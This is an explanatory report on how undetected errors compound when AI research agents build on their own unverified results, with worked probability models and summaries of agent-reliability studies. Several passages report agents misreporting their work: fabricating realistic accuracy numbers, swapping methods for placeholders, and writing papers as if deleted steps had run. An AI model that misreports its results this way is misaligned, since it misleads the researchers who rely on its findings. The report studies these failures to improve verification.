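# Error accumulation in AI research that builds on its own unverified results

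## Results that become premises for later results

Errors can accumulate in any field when later work relies on earlier results that nobody has properly checked. When AI systems do research, one system stores a finding, and another system (or the same one later) treats it as established and builds on it. If the finding was wrong, much of what follows may be wrong too, and readers of the final report see only a long and apparently well-supported body of work.

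The systems in question are AI agents, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes as "language models connected to tools and run in a loop". The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as one that handles at least one stage of research, such as choosing a hypothesis or running the experiments, and picks its own next action within that stage, which excludes a chatbot that answers a scientist's questions one at a time.

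In an AI-run research program, many such agents, or one agent over many sessions, work toward a common aim for days or weeks, and later sessions can read the output of earlier ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimization at Purdue University, ran several of these programs. They gave groups of commercial coding agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told the agents to make progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and eight proposed laboratory programs. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person, spending three working days on each item, would need more than seven months to review it all.

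### How a program reuses its own output

Reuse is partly necessary. An agent's working memory lasts for only one session, so anything the research program will need later has to be saved in a file.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a typical arrangement. Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception or flattery in small language models. Each agent starts every attempt in a fresh session, reads a memory file of what it has already tried, and consults a literature survey that all five can extend. It then posts its result and a snapshot of its code to a forum, where the other four can take over and modify the code. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the forum, and 17.1% when the researchers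 removed it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference means little.

Other designs divide the memory by which agents need it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) keeps one store of findings for the agents that direct the research and another of code documentation for the agents that execute it. This saves reading time, but it also means that the directing agents can receive a finding produced by a bug without seeing the code behind it. Carrying memory forward does seem to help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents across nine families of related tasks and found that those with access to their earlier code, hypotheses and procedures reached stronger solutions sooner on a fixed budget, though only one of the five kept a substantial advantage under stricter controls. The same paper calls for explicit tests of the assumptions that agents carry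 from one task to the next.

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an early system for reusing results from automated laboratories, which are groups of agents that read the literature, run experiments and write reports. The laboratories share a preprint server, a site for posting papers before peer review. When a laboratory uploads a paper, the server extracts the text and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The server also converts each search query into a vector and returns the papers whose vectors are closest to it. For each new project, the agents read five earlier agent papers and five papers from a public server.

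Schmidgall and Moor had one laboratory of AI agents look for prompting techniques that raise the score of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Over 40 papers, the best score rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory had no access to earlier agent papers, progress nearly stopped after about ten papers, at just under 74%. Three laboratories working in parallel and reading each other's papers reached 79.8%. The average paper cost about $3 and took 1.4 hours to produce.

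Some of those papers reported numbers that no experiment had produced. The laboratory's routine for repairing broken code sometimes removed an error by replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. In other cases, the program printed realistic accuracies drawn at random. Schmidgall and Moor caught this by checking code and output by hand before they reported any accuracy. But their server makes a paper available to every other laboratory as soon as it arrives, so agents could read a number before any person had looked at the code behind it.

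How much harm an invented number does depends on what the second laboratory takes from the first. If the second laboratory borrows a prompting technique, tests it afresh and reports its own score, the invented number wastes some effort at worst, because the new score doesn't depend on it. If it instead skips the test and writes "method X reaches 76%, so we start from X", the new paper depends on the old number being right. Schmidgall and Moor's agents had a benchmark to test against at each step, which probably limited the damage, but research on open-ended questions often has no such benchmark.

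### A program of six results

A *result* is a single research output that later work can use, such as a measurement, theorem, dataset, piece of code or conclusion. A *premise* is an earlier result whose correctness a later result relies on. A *dependency graph* shows each result as a point, with arrows from each premise to the results that use it.

Take an invented case. A company asks a group of agents to make a chatbot less deceptive, and the agents produce six results.

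| Result | What it states or does | Direct premises | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Code that counts deceptive answers to 1,000 test questions | none | 0 |
| Experiment A | Training method A cuts the count from 200 to 50 | scorer | 1 |
| Experiment B | Training method B cuts the count from 200 to 120 | scorer | 1 |
| Summary | Method A works better than method B | experiments A and B | 2 |
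| Training choice | The company should train its new chatbot with method A | summary | 3 |
| Safety conclusion | The new chatbot, with a count of 40, is honest enough to release | training choice, scorer | 4 |

A result's *ancestors* are all the results it depends on, directly or indirectly. The summary's ancestors are both experiments and, through them, the scorer. A result's *dependents* are all the results that depend on it, so the summary's dependents are the training choice and the safety conclusion. *Dependency depth* is the length of the longest chain of premises beneath a result. The safety conclusion has a depth of four because its longest chain runs through the training choice, the summary and an experiment to the scorer, even though it also uses the scorer directly.

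Suppose the scorer has a fault and reads only the first 100 words of each answer. Method A makes the chatbot long-winded, and 130 of its deceptive statements come after the hundredth word, so the true count for method A is 180, not 50. Method B produces short answers, so its count of 120 is right, and so is the original count of 200. Method B was therefore the better method, because it left fewer deceptive statements than method A.

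The scorer contains an *own error*, a mistake made in deriving the result itself. Experiment A contains an *inherited error*. The agent that ran it trained the model, called the scorer and copied the number correctly, but the number is wrong because the scorer is. The summary draws a valid inference from comparing 50 with 120, but it inherits the error and is also false, and the training choice is based on it. The safety conclusion is exposed to the same error even though the agents measured the new chatbot directly before reaching it, because they used the same scorer and the new chatbot is also long-winded.

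An error in the scorer and an error in the summary need different repairs. Because the scorer is faulty, an agent that suspects experiment A and reruns it will get 50 again, and will probably become more confident in that result. Correcting the number requires going back to the scorer. If the scorer were correct and the agent that wrote the summary had swapped the two columns, the experiments would be fine, and rechecking the summary against their results would be enough to fix the error.

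The 2026 paper *Who is the Agent to Blame?* studied systems in which several agents search for material and write a report with citations. It traced confirmed errors in the final reports to the agents that made them. In TrajectoryKit, every error began with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. Other agents introduced about 15% of the errors in Nvidia's AI-Q and about 47% in MS-Agent, and agents downstream passed these errors on. These differences suggest that the share of inherited errors depends heavily on how a system divides its work. The study covered single reports, not programs that run for weeks.

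### True, but no longer supported

Experiment B rests on a false premise, because the scorer does not count what it should, but its conclusion is true because the fault makes no difference to short answers. Nobody in the program knows this. Once someone discovers the fault, the accurate label for the result is "unsupported" until someone scores the answers again. Rejecting it as false would be a new mistake, and keeping it because it is probably fine would mean accepting it without evidence. In this report, "inherited error" covers both a result that is false because of a bad premise and one that has only lost its support.

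In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, agents built software to prove limits on how good a solution to an optimization problem can be. Each limit came with a certificate that a separate program checks, and the agents reported certified limits for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent later audited the checking program and found that it had accepted steps it should have rejected, including some arithmetic that was off by up to about two parts in ten billion. The agents repaired the software, withdrew the claim and rechecked the old records, and 188 passed. New runs raised the total to 203. No one showed that any of the original 269 limits was false, so they may all be correct, even though the agents had not proved all of them as they claimed.

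A finding that was sound when an agent stored it can also become unsound if a dataset changes or a test gets stricter. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) points out that every record in a memory can be accurate even though the grounds for the memory's verdicts have failed somewhere else. Ding and colleagues similarly criticize agents' memory stores in general because each reuse of a record implicitly treats a check made under different conditions as still valid.

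### Accepted and verified

All six results in the invented program were *accepted*, meaning only that later agents used them. None was *verified*, which requires passing a check stronger than the process that produced the result. A second agent can't verify experiment A by reading the report and finding it convincing, because the report contains no trace of the fault. A person who reads fifty complete answers and compares their own count with the scorer's does verify at least the scorer.

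Chen and colleagues checked both the scores and the tests behind them. A separate program loads each trained model and scores it on test data that the agents never see, so an agent cannot post a made-up score. To check the further premise that a test measures deception, the researchers read about 25 raw examples and 25 model responses before admitting any benchmark. This was feasible because people had chosen a modest number of benchmarks, but the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could rerun.

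In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to also write the tests used in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They warn that a flaw in an agent-made metric would pass to all the later research that optimises against it, a problem the faulty scorer shows on a small scale.

### Why honest mistakes are enough

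This can happen without any agent lying or sabotaging the work. The agent that wrote the scorer made a programming mistake, the other agents relied on the scorer's output in good faith, and nobody checked it against a hand count. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also set sabotage aside and argue that safety assessments could be badly misleading without it. An agent that did want to mislead could spread false results through the same channels as ordinary mistakes.

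Schmidgall and Moor describe an agent that planned a method that depends on temperature sampling, a setting that makes a model's answers vary at random. The model it was using did not allow the setting, so the agent deleted it to clear the resulting error. It then wrote the paper as though the method had run as planned, because the system gave it no way to revise the plan. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a later experiment in which agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (refusals from an overloaded service) as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

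Once an error is stored in an agent's memory, reuse can multiply it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a stored error shapes an agent's next attempts, and the record of those attempts becomes the next entry. Deleting the first entry may leave the entries derived from it in place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, discusses DeepScientist, a system that promotes validated findings and uses them to guide a month of experiments. An early wrong finding would affect everything downstream, and the survey notes that DeepScientist's evaluation did not test whether the system could recover from one.

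Outsiders often lack the records that would make it easier to catch errors the agents miss. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run had been released for only 38%.

Human scientists also build on work they have not checked, and this sometimes leads them into error. An AI-run research program does this much faster and in much greater volume, and copies of a single model often write, read and review the work.

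## How small error rates combine along a chain of results

Suppose every result in a program has the same small chance, e, of containing an own error that nobody detects, and that a mistake in one result makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. One result is then free of own error with probability 1 − e, and two are both free of it with probability (1 − e)². If a conclusion has n results behind it, itself included, the chance that none of them contains a mistake is

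(1 − e)^n

If each result has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is 74% for ten results and 40% for thirty. Someone who audits one derivation at random will find it sound 97 times out of 100, yet a conclusion that depends on all thirty more likely than not relies on at least one mistake.

If each of n results has a small, independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that none is wrong is close to exp(−en), where en is the expected number of errors. Halving the error rate therefore lets a research program include about twice as many results at the same risk. The chance of no error falls to one half when n reaches roughly 0.69/e, which is about 23 results at a 3% error rate.

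For a 90% chance that thirty results contain no mistake, the error rate e has to be near 0.35% per result, between eight and nine times lower than 3%. Checking can close much of that gap. If a check catches 80% of each result's own errors and the agents repair them, the remaining rate is 0.6%, and the chance that all thirty results are correct rises from 40% to 83%. But if the program grows to 300 results, that chance drops to 16% even with the check. A single check of fixed quality lets a program run longer before a mistake becomes likely, but it doesn't remove the limit. Checks that keep returning to old results behave differently.

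### Why depth is a poor guide to n

The number n includes every ancestor, not only those on the longest chain. Three programs can all have a dependency depth of five and carry very different risks:

| Structure beneath the conclusion | Results, including the conclusion | Chance of no error at e = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| A single chain | 6 | 83% |
| Two results at each level, both used by everything one level up | 11 | 72% |
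| A full tree, with two new premises for every result | 63 | 15% |

The full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 results. The 32 at the bottom depend on no other results, and the chance that all 32 are correct is already down to 38%.

An ancestor counts once, however many routes lead to it. In the invented chatbot program, three routes run from the safety conclusion back to the scorer, but the scorer is a single piece of code, so n is six. Sharing premises this way makes an error-free program more likely, but it also means that an error in the scorer affects almost every result.

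### Changing the assumptions

Error rates differ between results, since copying a number from a file is less error-prone than designing an experiment. The chance of no error is then the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where each e is the error rate of one result. For a given average rate, this product is largest when all the rates are equal, but the difference is usually small. For example, if 27 of thirty results have an error rate of 1% and the other three have a rate of 21%, the average is 3% and the chance of no error is 38%, compared with 40% if all thirty had a rate of 3%.

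Whether the errors are independent matters more. Suppose that nine programs in ten have a sound setup and an error rate of 1%, while the tenth has a bad setup and a rate of 21%. The average over all programs is again 3%, but the chance that a program of thirty results has no error rises to 67%. The average number of errors per program is unchanged, but most of the errors are now in the bad programs, which contain about six each.

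There is some evidence that agents' errors cluster. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) compared agents' errors on simulated retail-service tasks with a random process that had the same average error rate but independent errors. The agents' errors clustered more and came in large bursts more often. But the study's measure does not separate agents' own errors from inherited ones, and inheritance alone would produce bursts.

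The formula also treats every error as fatal to the conclusion, but only some are. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents for drug discovery, gives the example of an agent that picks a form of a protein that plays no part in the disease. Every later search for molecules that bind to that protein is scientifically worthless, however well the agents carry it out. Cao and colleagues assert that errors in such pipelines accumulate multiplicatively, but did not measure this. Other errors do no harm, as with the faulty scorer and the short answers in experiment B.

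If only a fifth of errors affect the conclusion, the effective error rate falls from 3% to 0.6%. The chance that no error affects the conclusion is then 83% for thirty results, and for the 63-result tree it rises from 15% to 68%. A check that catches 80% of errors would produce the same figures, but the program is in a weaker position here because its conclusion may be true but has lost part of its support.

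Agents might also notice and repair an early mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in the complete logs of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's model Claude to annotate the logs. The fault that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, contrary evidence appeared in the log before the failure, but the agents did not act on it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the wrong information.

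Those figures cannot give a recovery rate, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and most successful repairs would be in the other runs. They do suggest that agents can continue despite having contrary evidence. Song and Cai found much more recovery in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects. Agents left a wrong belief state with probability 0.97, though they also left a successful one with probability 0.82. An agent that opens a drawer learns at once whether the object is there, whereas a research program that has misread its data may not get such clear feedback for a long time.

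Checks, harmless errors and later repairs all lower e in the formula. If checks catch 80% of errors and only a fifth of the rest matter, e falls from 3% to 0.12%, and the chance that thirty results contain no damaging error is 96%. The 40% figure is therefore a pessimistic baseline for a program with any useful checking, though research programs rarely measure the quantities that determine how pessimistic it is.

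A conclusion can also have two separate lines of support, either of which would be enough. If each line contains thirty results and they have none in common, the chance that at least one line is free of error is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If they share twenty of the thirty results, the chance falls to 51%, because an error in any of the twenty undermines both lines. These figures don't apply to designs that vote at each step instead of once at the end. A second line helps only when each line can establish the conclusion alone. The invented safety conclusion needs both the training choice and the scorer, so adding either one to its premises raised its risk of error.

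### A half-life for AI agents

A closely related formula may describe how an agent's success rate falls as its task gets longer. METR, a research organisation, ran AI agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured the length of each task by the time people need for it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those human minutes. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the *hazard rate*. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of success on a task of length t is

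S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord's suggested mechanism is a chain like the one above: a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole.

The formula predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as its half-life. The fraction falls to about a seventh for 90% success and about a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a half-life of one hour would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

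Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison. The fit was good but not perfect. A constant hazard rate predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, had a half-life of 59 minutes and reached 80% success on tasks of up to 15 minutes, a quarter of that length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports that across models the 80% lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths.

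People's results departed from the curve more clearly than the agents' did. About half of the people succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then imply a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the average might mix people of different ability. He also took the agents' closer fit to the curve as a sign that they recover poorly from mistakes. METR's staff, however, read 63 failed runs and judged that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

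In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. A k below 1 also accounts for the gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons, since a ratio of four to six between them corresponds to a k of roughly 0.8 to 0.6.

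If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. Agents would then succeed more often on very long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts, but less often on short ones. Ord points out that the Weibull curve puts the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, although the two fit the data about equally well. The existing data therefore don't support a confident estimate of such a threshold.

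Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that a curve like this cannot establish a falling hazard rate, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. The hazard rate is constant within every task, but the average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard rate, success would fall from 45% to 20%. The combined curve is flatter because the agent fails nearly all the hard two-hour tasks, so the easy ones account for almost every remaining success. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

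Running the same task more than once can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task expose an agent to as much risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the chance of completing the two-hour task. If the risk instead rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the single task with the same chance of success is less than two hours long. In Zhao's model, it is 2^(1/k) times as long as the repeated task.

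Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs and found no model with statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for the five strongest models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, they pointed to a rising rate for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test using runs from different batches, but for none of ten models when he included all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

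The test also requires a two-hour task to behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data cannot confirm this, because no task appears at two lengths. As tasks take people longer, their difficulty for agents may grow faster than their length. For now, a constant rate remains a reasonable starting assumption, and there is no secure basis for adjusting it up or down.

A half-life also doesn't give a value for e. METR's scoring programs check results against set criteria for success, so they count every failure, whereas e covers only the mistakes that go unnoticed in a research program. An agent that fails often but always reports its failures could have a short half-life and do little damage to later work.

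### Counting steps instead of minutes

The time a task takes a human is a rough stand-in for the number of dependent steps. Mittal (2026) counted the steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. She tested nine models, most of them small or old by 2026 standards, on four artificial tasks with exact answers. Constant-rate decay fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

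A constant error rate fit the results poorly where the task looked most like agent work. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and must inspect each point to find the next. The 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87% of chains of eight, and 13% of chains of sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, 87% at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, fell from 67% at eight links to 27% at sixteen, where a constant rate would imply 45%. The scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about fifteen runs for each figure, but a fall from 87% to 13% is too large to attribute to chance.

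Mittal also found that accuracy per step, averaged over long runs, fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some of the later errors may be inherited, for example from a wrong account balance early in a bookkeeping task, so the drop does not show that the models were making new mistakes more often. To separate new errors from inherited ones, an experiment has to control which earlier results the model works from.

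### Separating own errors from inherited errors

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on chains of calls to software tools. Each tool converts one number into another by a formula the model cannot see, and whether the new number is odd or even determines which tool the model should call next. The researchers scored every chain under two conditions. In one, the model received the correct earlier answers at each step, so earlier mistakes could not carry over. In the other, it continued from whatever it had done before, including any mistakes.

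For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, accuracy averaged over all the steps in a chain was as follows:

| Steps in the chain | Given correct earlier answers | Using its own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The decline from 0.70 to 0.54 reflects errors made at the step itself, which became more common in longer chains. The gap between 0.54 and 0.17 comes from the model's earlier mistakes. The chain formula predicts the right-hand column fairly well. A model that is right 57% of the time at each step and never recovers from a mistake should average 0.21 over six steps, and one that is right 54% of the time should average 0.15 over eight.

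That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring made recovery impossible. After one wrong call, the model never receives the number it needs to return to the correct sequence, and none of the 869 steps taken after an error counted as correct. Noorain and colleagues therefore rescored each call by whether it was right for the number the model actually had. By that standard, accuracy after an error was 15% lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% lower for the other small model, Allam-2-7B, so a first error does seem to raise the rate of new ones. But most of the original loss was inheritance in the strict sense, meaning correct steps taken from a wrong starting point.

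The large losses occurred only in these two models. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps that used its own earlier answers, and gpt-oss-120b made one fresh error. Llama-3.3-70B lost 19% of its accuracy to earlier mistakes on six-step chains, but that figure comes from only twelve tasks. Errors can spread only after a model makes one, so tasks this easy reveal little about how errors spread in larger models.

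### Dependency span and depth in longer work

Much stronger models have the same problem on harder tasks. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested five large models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 68 data-analysis sessions. The sessions average 33 requests, and later requests use definitions and numbers from earlier ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% correctly. Accuracy across the models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session.

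Xu and colleagues measured two features of the dependencies between requests. *Dependency span* is the distance from the current request back to the furthest earlier one it uses directly, and it averaged about 11 requests. *Dependency breadth* is the number of earlier requests the current one uses directly, and it averaged 2.9. Accuracy fell as either increased. Both differ from dependency depth, since a single link can span twenty requests.

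The 47-point fall does not measure accumulated error alone, because the kinds of request also varied in difficulty. The models got 44% right when a request set up a new part of the analysis, and 22% when it asked them to return to an earlier version. A better guide is Xu and colleagues' classification of 3,207 wrong answers by cause, which they produced using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. People who relabelled a sample without seeing Codex's labels agreed with 82% of them. Errors specific to long sessions made up between 52% and 69% of the total, depending on the model. The largest group of these was "cascade errors", another name for inherited errors, in which the current step is correct but uses a wrong intermediate result. Inherited error therefore also occurs in large models doing realistic work.

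The researchers also tried clearing GPT-5.4's stored variables and intermediate results once during a session, while keeping the conversation. Later accuracy rose slightly in sessions that had been going badly or moderately well, and fell substantially in those that had been going well. The reset may have removed errors from the first group and useful work from the second. But they sorted the sessions by accuracy in the original run, and even without a reset, some unusually bad sessions would improve on a second attempt and some unusually good ones would get worse. Without a second run that keeps the stored results, it is hard to tell how much the reset contributed.

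Song and Cai varied dependency depth in a puzzle where an agent has to track a changing set of facts. The average divergence between paired runs rose from 0.12 at depth one to 1.90 at depth two, then stayed between 1.88 and 1.95 at depths of four, six and eight. Song and Cai do not name the model they tested, so it is unclear whether the jump would appear in a stronger one.

This levelling off is compatible with the chain formula, which gives the chance that an error exists, not how much damage it does. Once an agent has badly misunderstood the puzzle, greater depth may add little further damage. However, the puzzle contains a fixed set of facts, while a research program keeps adding results that can inherit the error.

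## How much checking is needed to stop errors from spreading

A mistake spreads only through results that use it. *FoE* (2026), a paper on errors in language models' reasoning, treats this spread as a *branching process*, in which each wrong result leads on average to ρ further wrong results that use it directly. If ρ is 0.8, one mistake leads to at most five wrong results on average, including the original, however long the research continues. If ρ is 1.2, the expected total passes 200 after twenty generations and keeps growing.

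Checking lowers ρ by taking wrong results out of use, so enough checking should turn growth into decline. In 2023, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer, Mossel and Sudan proved that such an amount exists in a model called the *cumulative knowledge process*. In the chain formula, each result was checked only once, when it was new. In the cumulative knowledge process, agents also check older results, so they can still find errors they missed at first.

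### One result at a time

The model adds results one by one, in four steps:

1. An agent derives a new result from one accepted result, its *parent*. Popular results attract more new work: the chance of picking a parent is proportional to one plus the number of accepted results that already use it directly.
2. With probability e, the agent makes an own error.
3. With probability p, the agent runs a check. It examines the new result, then the parent, then the parent's parent, up to k steps back. It stops at the first result that contains an own error or that someone has already marked as false.
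4. If the check finds such a result, the agent marks it as false, together with everything on the path from it to the new result. Nobody builds on marked results again.

Here is a short run with k = 2, starting from a correct result A. Only B contains an own error.

| New result | Parent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | None |
| C | B | None |
| D | C | None |
| E | B | None |
| F | D | Examines D and C, finds nothing wrong |
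| G | C | Examines C and B, finds the error, marks B, C and G |
| H | D | Examines D, sees that C is marked, marks D and H |

E and F, which both depend on B, remain in use at the end. The check on F missed the error because B was three steps back. E was never on a checked path, and no agent in the model goes through all the results that depend on an error to withdraw them. In the model, every result that depends on one with an error of its own counts as false, so the "false" results include those that have only lost their support, like experiment B in the chatbot program.

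### The thresholds

In the simplest version of the model, the first result is wrong and later results introduce no new errors. Every later result depends on that first mistake, and the question is whether checks eventually mark all of these results as wrong.

| Share of new results checked (p) | Checking depth (k) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6/7 or more (about 86%) | 5 or more | Errors die out with certainty |
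| Up to 1/4 | 2 or more, even unlimited | Errors can survive forever |
| Anything below 100% | 2 | Errors can survive forever |
| Between 1/4 and 6/7 | 3 or more | Open |
| 6/7 or more, but below 100% | 3 or 4 | Open |

"Can survive" means that the chance of wrong results staying in use forever is above zero.

The limit of 1/4 comes from a counting argument. Accepted wrong results form connected groups, which separate when a check marks the results between them. Take the number of groups and add the number of *tips*, the results that nobody has built on yet. An unchecked new result adds a tip unless its parent was itself a tip, and more than half the time it was not, so the expected gain is at least (1 − p)/2 per step. A check can remove the source of a group and sometimes a tip as well, at an average cost of less than 3p/2. The count therefore changes on average by more than

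(1 − p)/2 − 3p/2 = 1/2 − 2p

and keeps growing for any p up to 1/4. Unlimited depth does not help, because a check that reaches the original mistake still marks only one path and leaves the side branches in use.

At k = 2, most checks don't reach back far enough to find the evidence. Suppose agents have marked a wrong result, but one of its dependents, R, is still in use and has one dependent. An agent can discover that R is unsupported only by building directly on it, because a new result built any lower down is at least three steps from the marked one. As the group beneath R grows, a smaller share of new results builds directly on R. In a group of fifty, R has a weight of 2 out of 99, so about 2% of the new results that join the group build on it.

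The chance that R is still undiscovered after t additions is at least roughly 1/t. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without bound, so the expected size of the group when someone discovers R is infinite. By then the group contains many other results in the same position as R. Agents can keep missing the problem even if they check 99% of new results.

Deeper checks can reach the source from more of the group. The proof that errors die out gives each accepted wrong result a weight that doubles with every step away from the source. A check that reaches the source removes it and moves everything else at least one step closer to a source, which at least halves the total weight. This outweighs the growth from unchecked additions if p is at least 6/7 and p(2k − 3) is at least 6, where k is the depth of the check. At p = 6/7, the second condition requires a depth of at least five, and no p can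 satisfy it at a depth of four. Both conditions reflect the limits of this proof, and the true tipping point could be well below 6/7.

### What is left when errors die out

In the full model, agents keep making new errors at rate e. With e = 3%, the proof works at a depth of five if agents check at least about 86% of new results, barely more than in the simple version. If they check less than about 14%, errors can survive at any depth.

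"Dying out" here means that agents eventually mark each error and all its dependents, while newer errors keep arriving. Under the conditions of the proof, the expected number of accepted false results at any time is less than e(1 − p)/(1 − e) times the expected number of true ones. With e = 3% and p = 86%, that is about one false result for every 230 true ones. Own errors that escape a check on arrival already make up e(1 − p), or 0.42%, of new results, so inherited errors can add very little. The share of accepted results that are false can't fall much lower either, because agents look back only at results they build on, and some recent errors have no dependents yet.

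Checking takes about five examinations per new result, since 86% of the time an agent examines the new result and up to five earlier ones. This number does not rise as the program grows, which makes the theorem attractive for long programs. But each examination has to find any error that originated in the result being examined, and for an experiment that may mean running it again.

A weaker guarantee covers programs that check less often but look much further back. If agents check one new result in six and go back 38 steps, errors can survive forever, but the largest connected group of accepted false results almost certainly stays below a constant times t^0.55 after t results. Its share of the whole program therefore shrinks towards zero. The guarantee does not limit the total number of false results across all groups. The constant is also about 65 million at that depth, so the limit is smaller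 than the program itself only after more than 10^17 results, which is more than any real program would produce.

### Several premises, sabotage and imperfect checks

Most research results have more than one premise. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to such results, to other rules for choosing premises, and to results inserted by an adversary. It proves that for any error rate below 100%, errors still die out if checks are frequent and deep enough and adversarial results are rare enough.

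Extra premises give a check more routes back to an error. In the simple version, with popular results still attracting more work, Brandenberger and colleagues found that a depth of three is enough if every result has at least two premises, and a depth of two if it has at least three. For one premise they give a depth of four, but a correction to the original proof raised that figure to five, so their other depths may also be one step too low. Extra premises also add to the work of each check. If every result has three premises, a full search five steps back can cover 363 earlier results. That number doesn't depend on the program's size, but few programs could do that much checking.

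Checking further back does not necessarily make up for checking less often. In the simple model where each result has one premise, checking six in seven new results five steps back eliminates errors, while checking one in four twenty steps back may not, even though the second policy allows slightly more examinations. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that in this model, checking more often or further back never lets errors survive where they would otherwise have died out. Their simulations suggest that this also holds when results have several premises.

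They also found a simple lower limit on p. At any moment, some accepted false results are *sources*: either they contain an own error or one of their premises is already marked. An unchecked own error adds a source, with probability e(1 − p). A check on a soundly derived result removes at most one, with probability at most p(1 − e). The number of sources therefore changes on average by at least

e(1 − p) − p(1 − e) = e − p

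so errors can survive whenever p is below e, at any depth. A field where 30% of results contain own errors needs checks on at least 30% of new results, and probably many more. This applies to checks that stop at the first source. If agents check each premise separately, the average number of premises multiplies p in the condition.

According to the formula, errors can die out despite some sabotage. Suppose agents check 95% of ordinary results five steps back, the ordinary error rate is 3%, and each adversarial result has one premise. Errors then die out if up to about 9% of all results are adversarial. If agents check only 86% of ordinary results, errors die out only if almost no results are adversarial.

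Checks may also miss errors. If a check detects a result's own error with probability d, the theorems on errors dying out still hold with pd in place of p. A checker that finds 90% of real errors (90% recall) has to examine about 95% of new results to reach the 86% threshold. With recall below 86%, the proof does not guarantee that errors die out, even if agents check every result.
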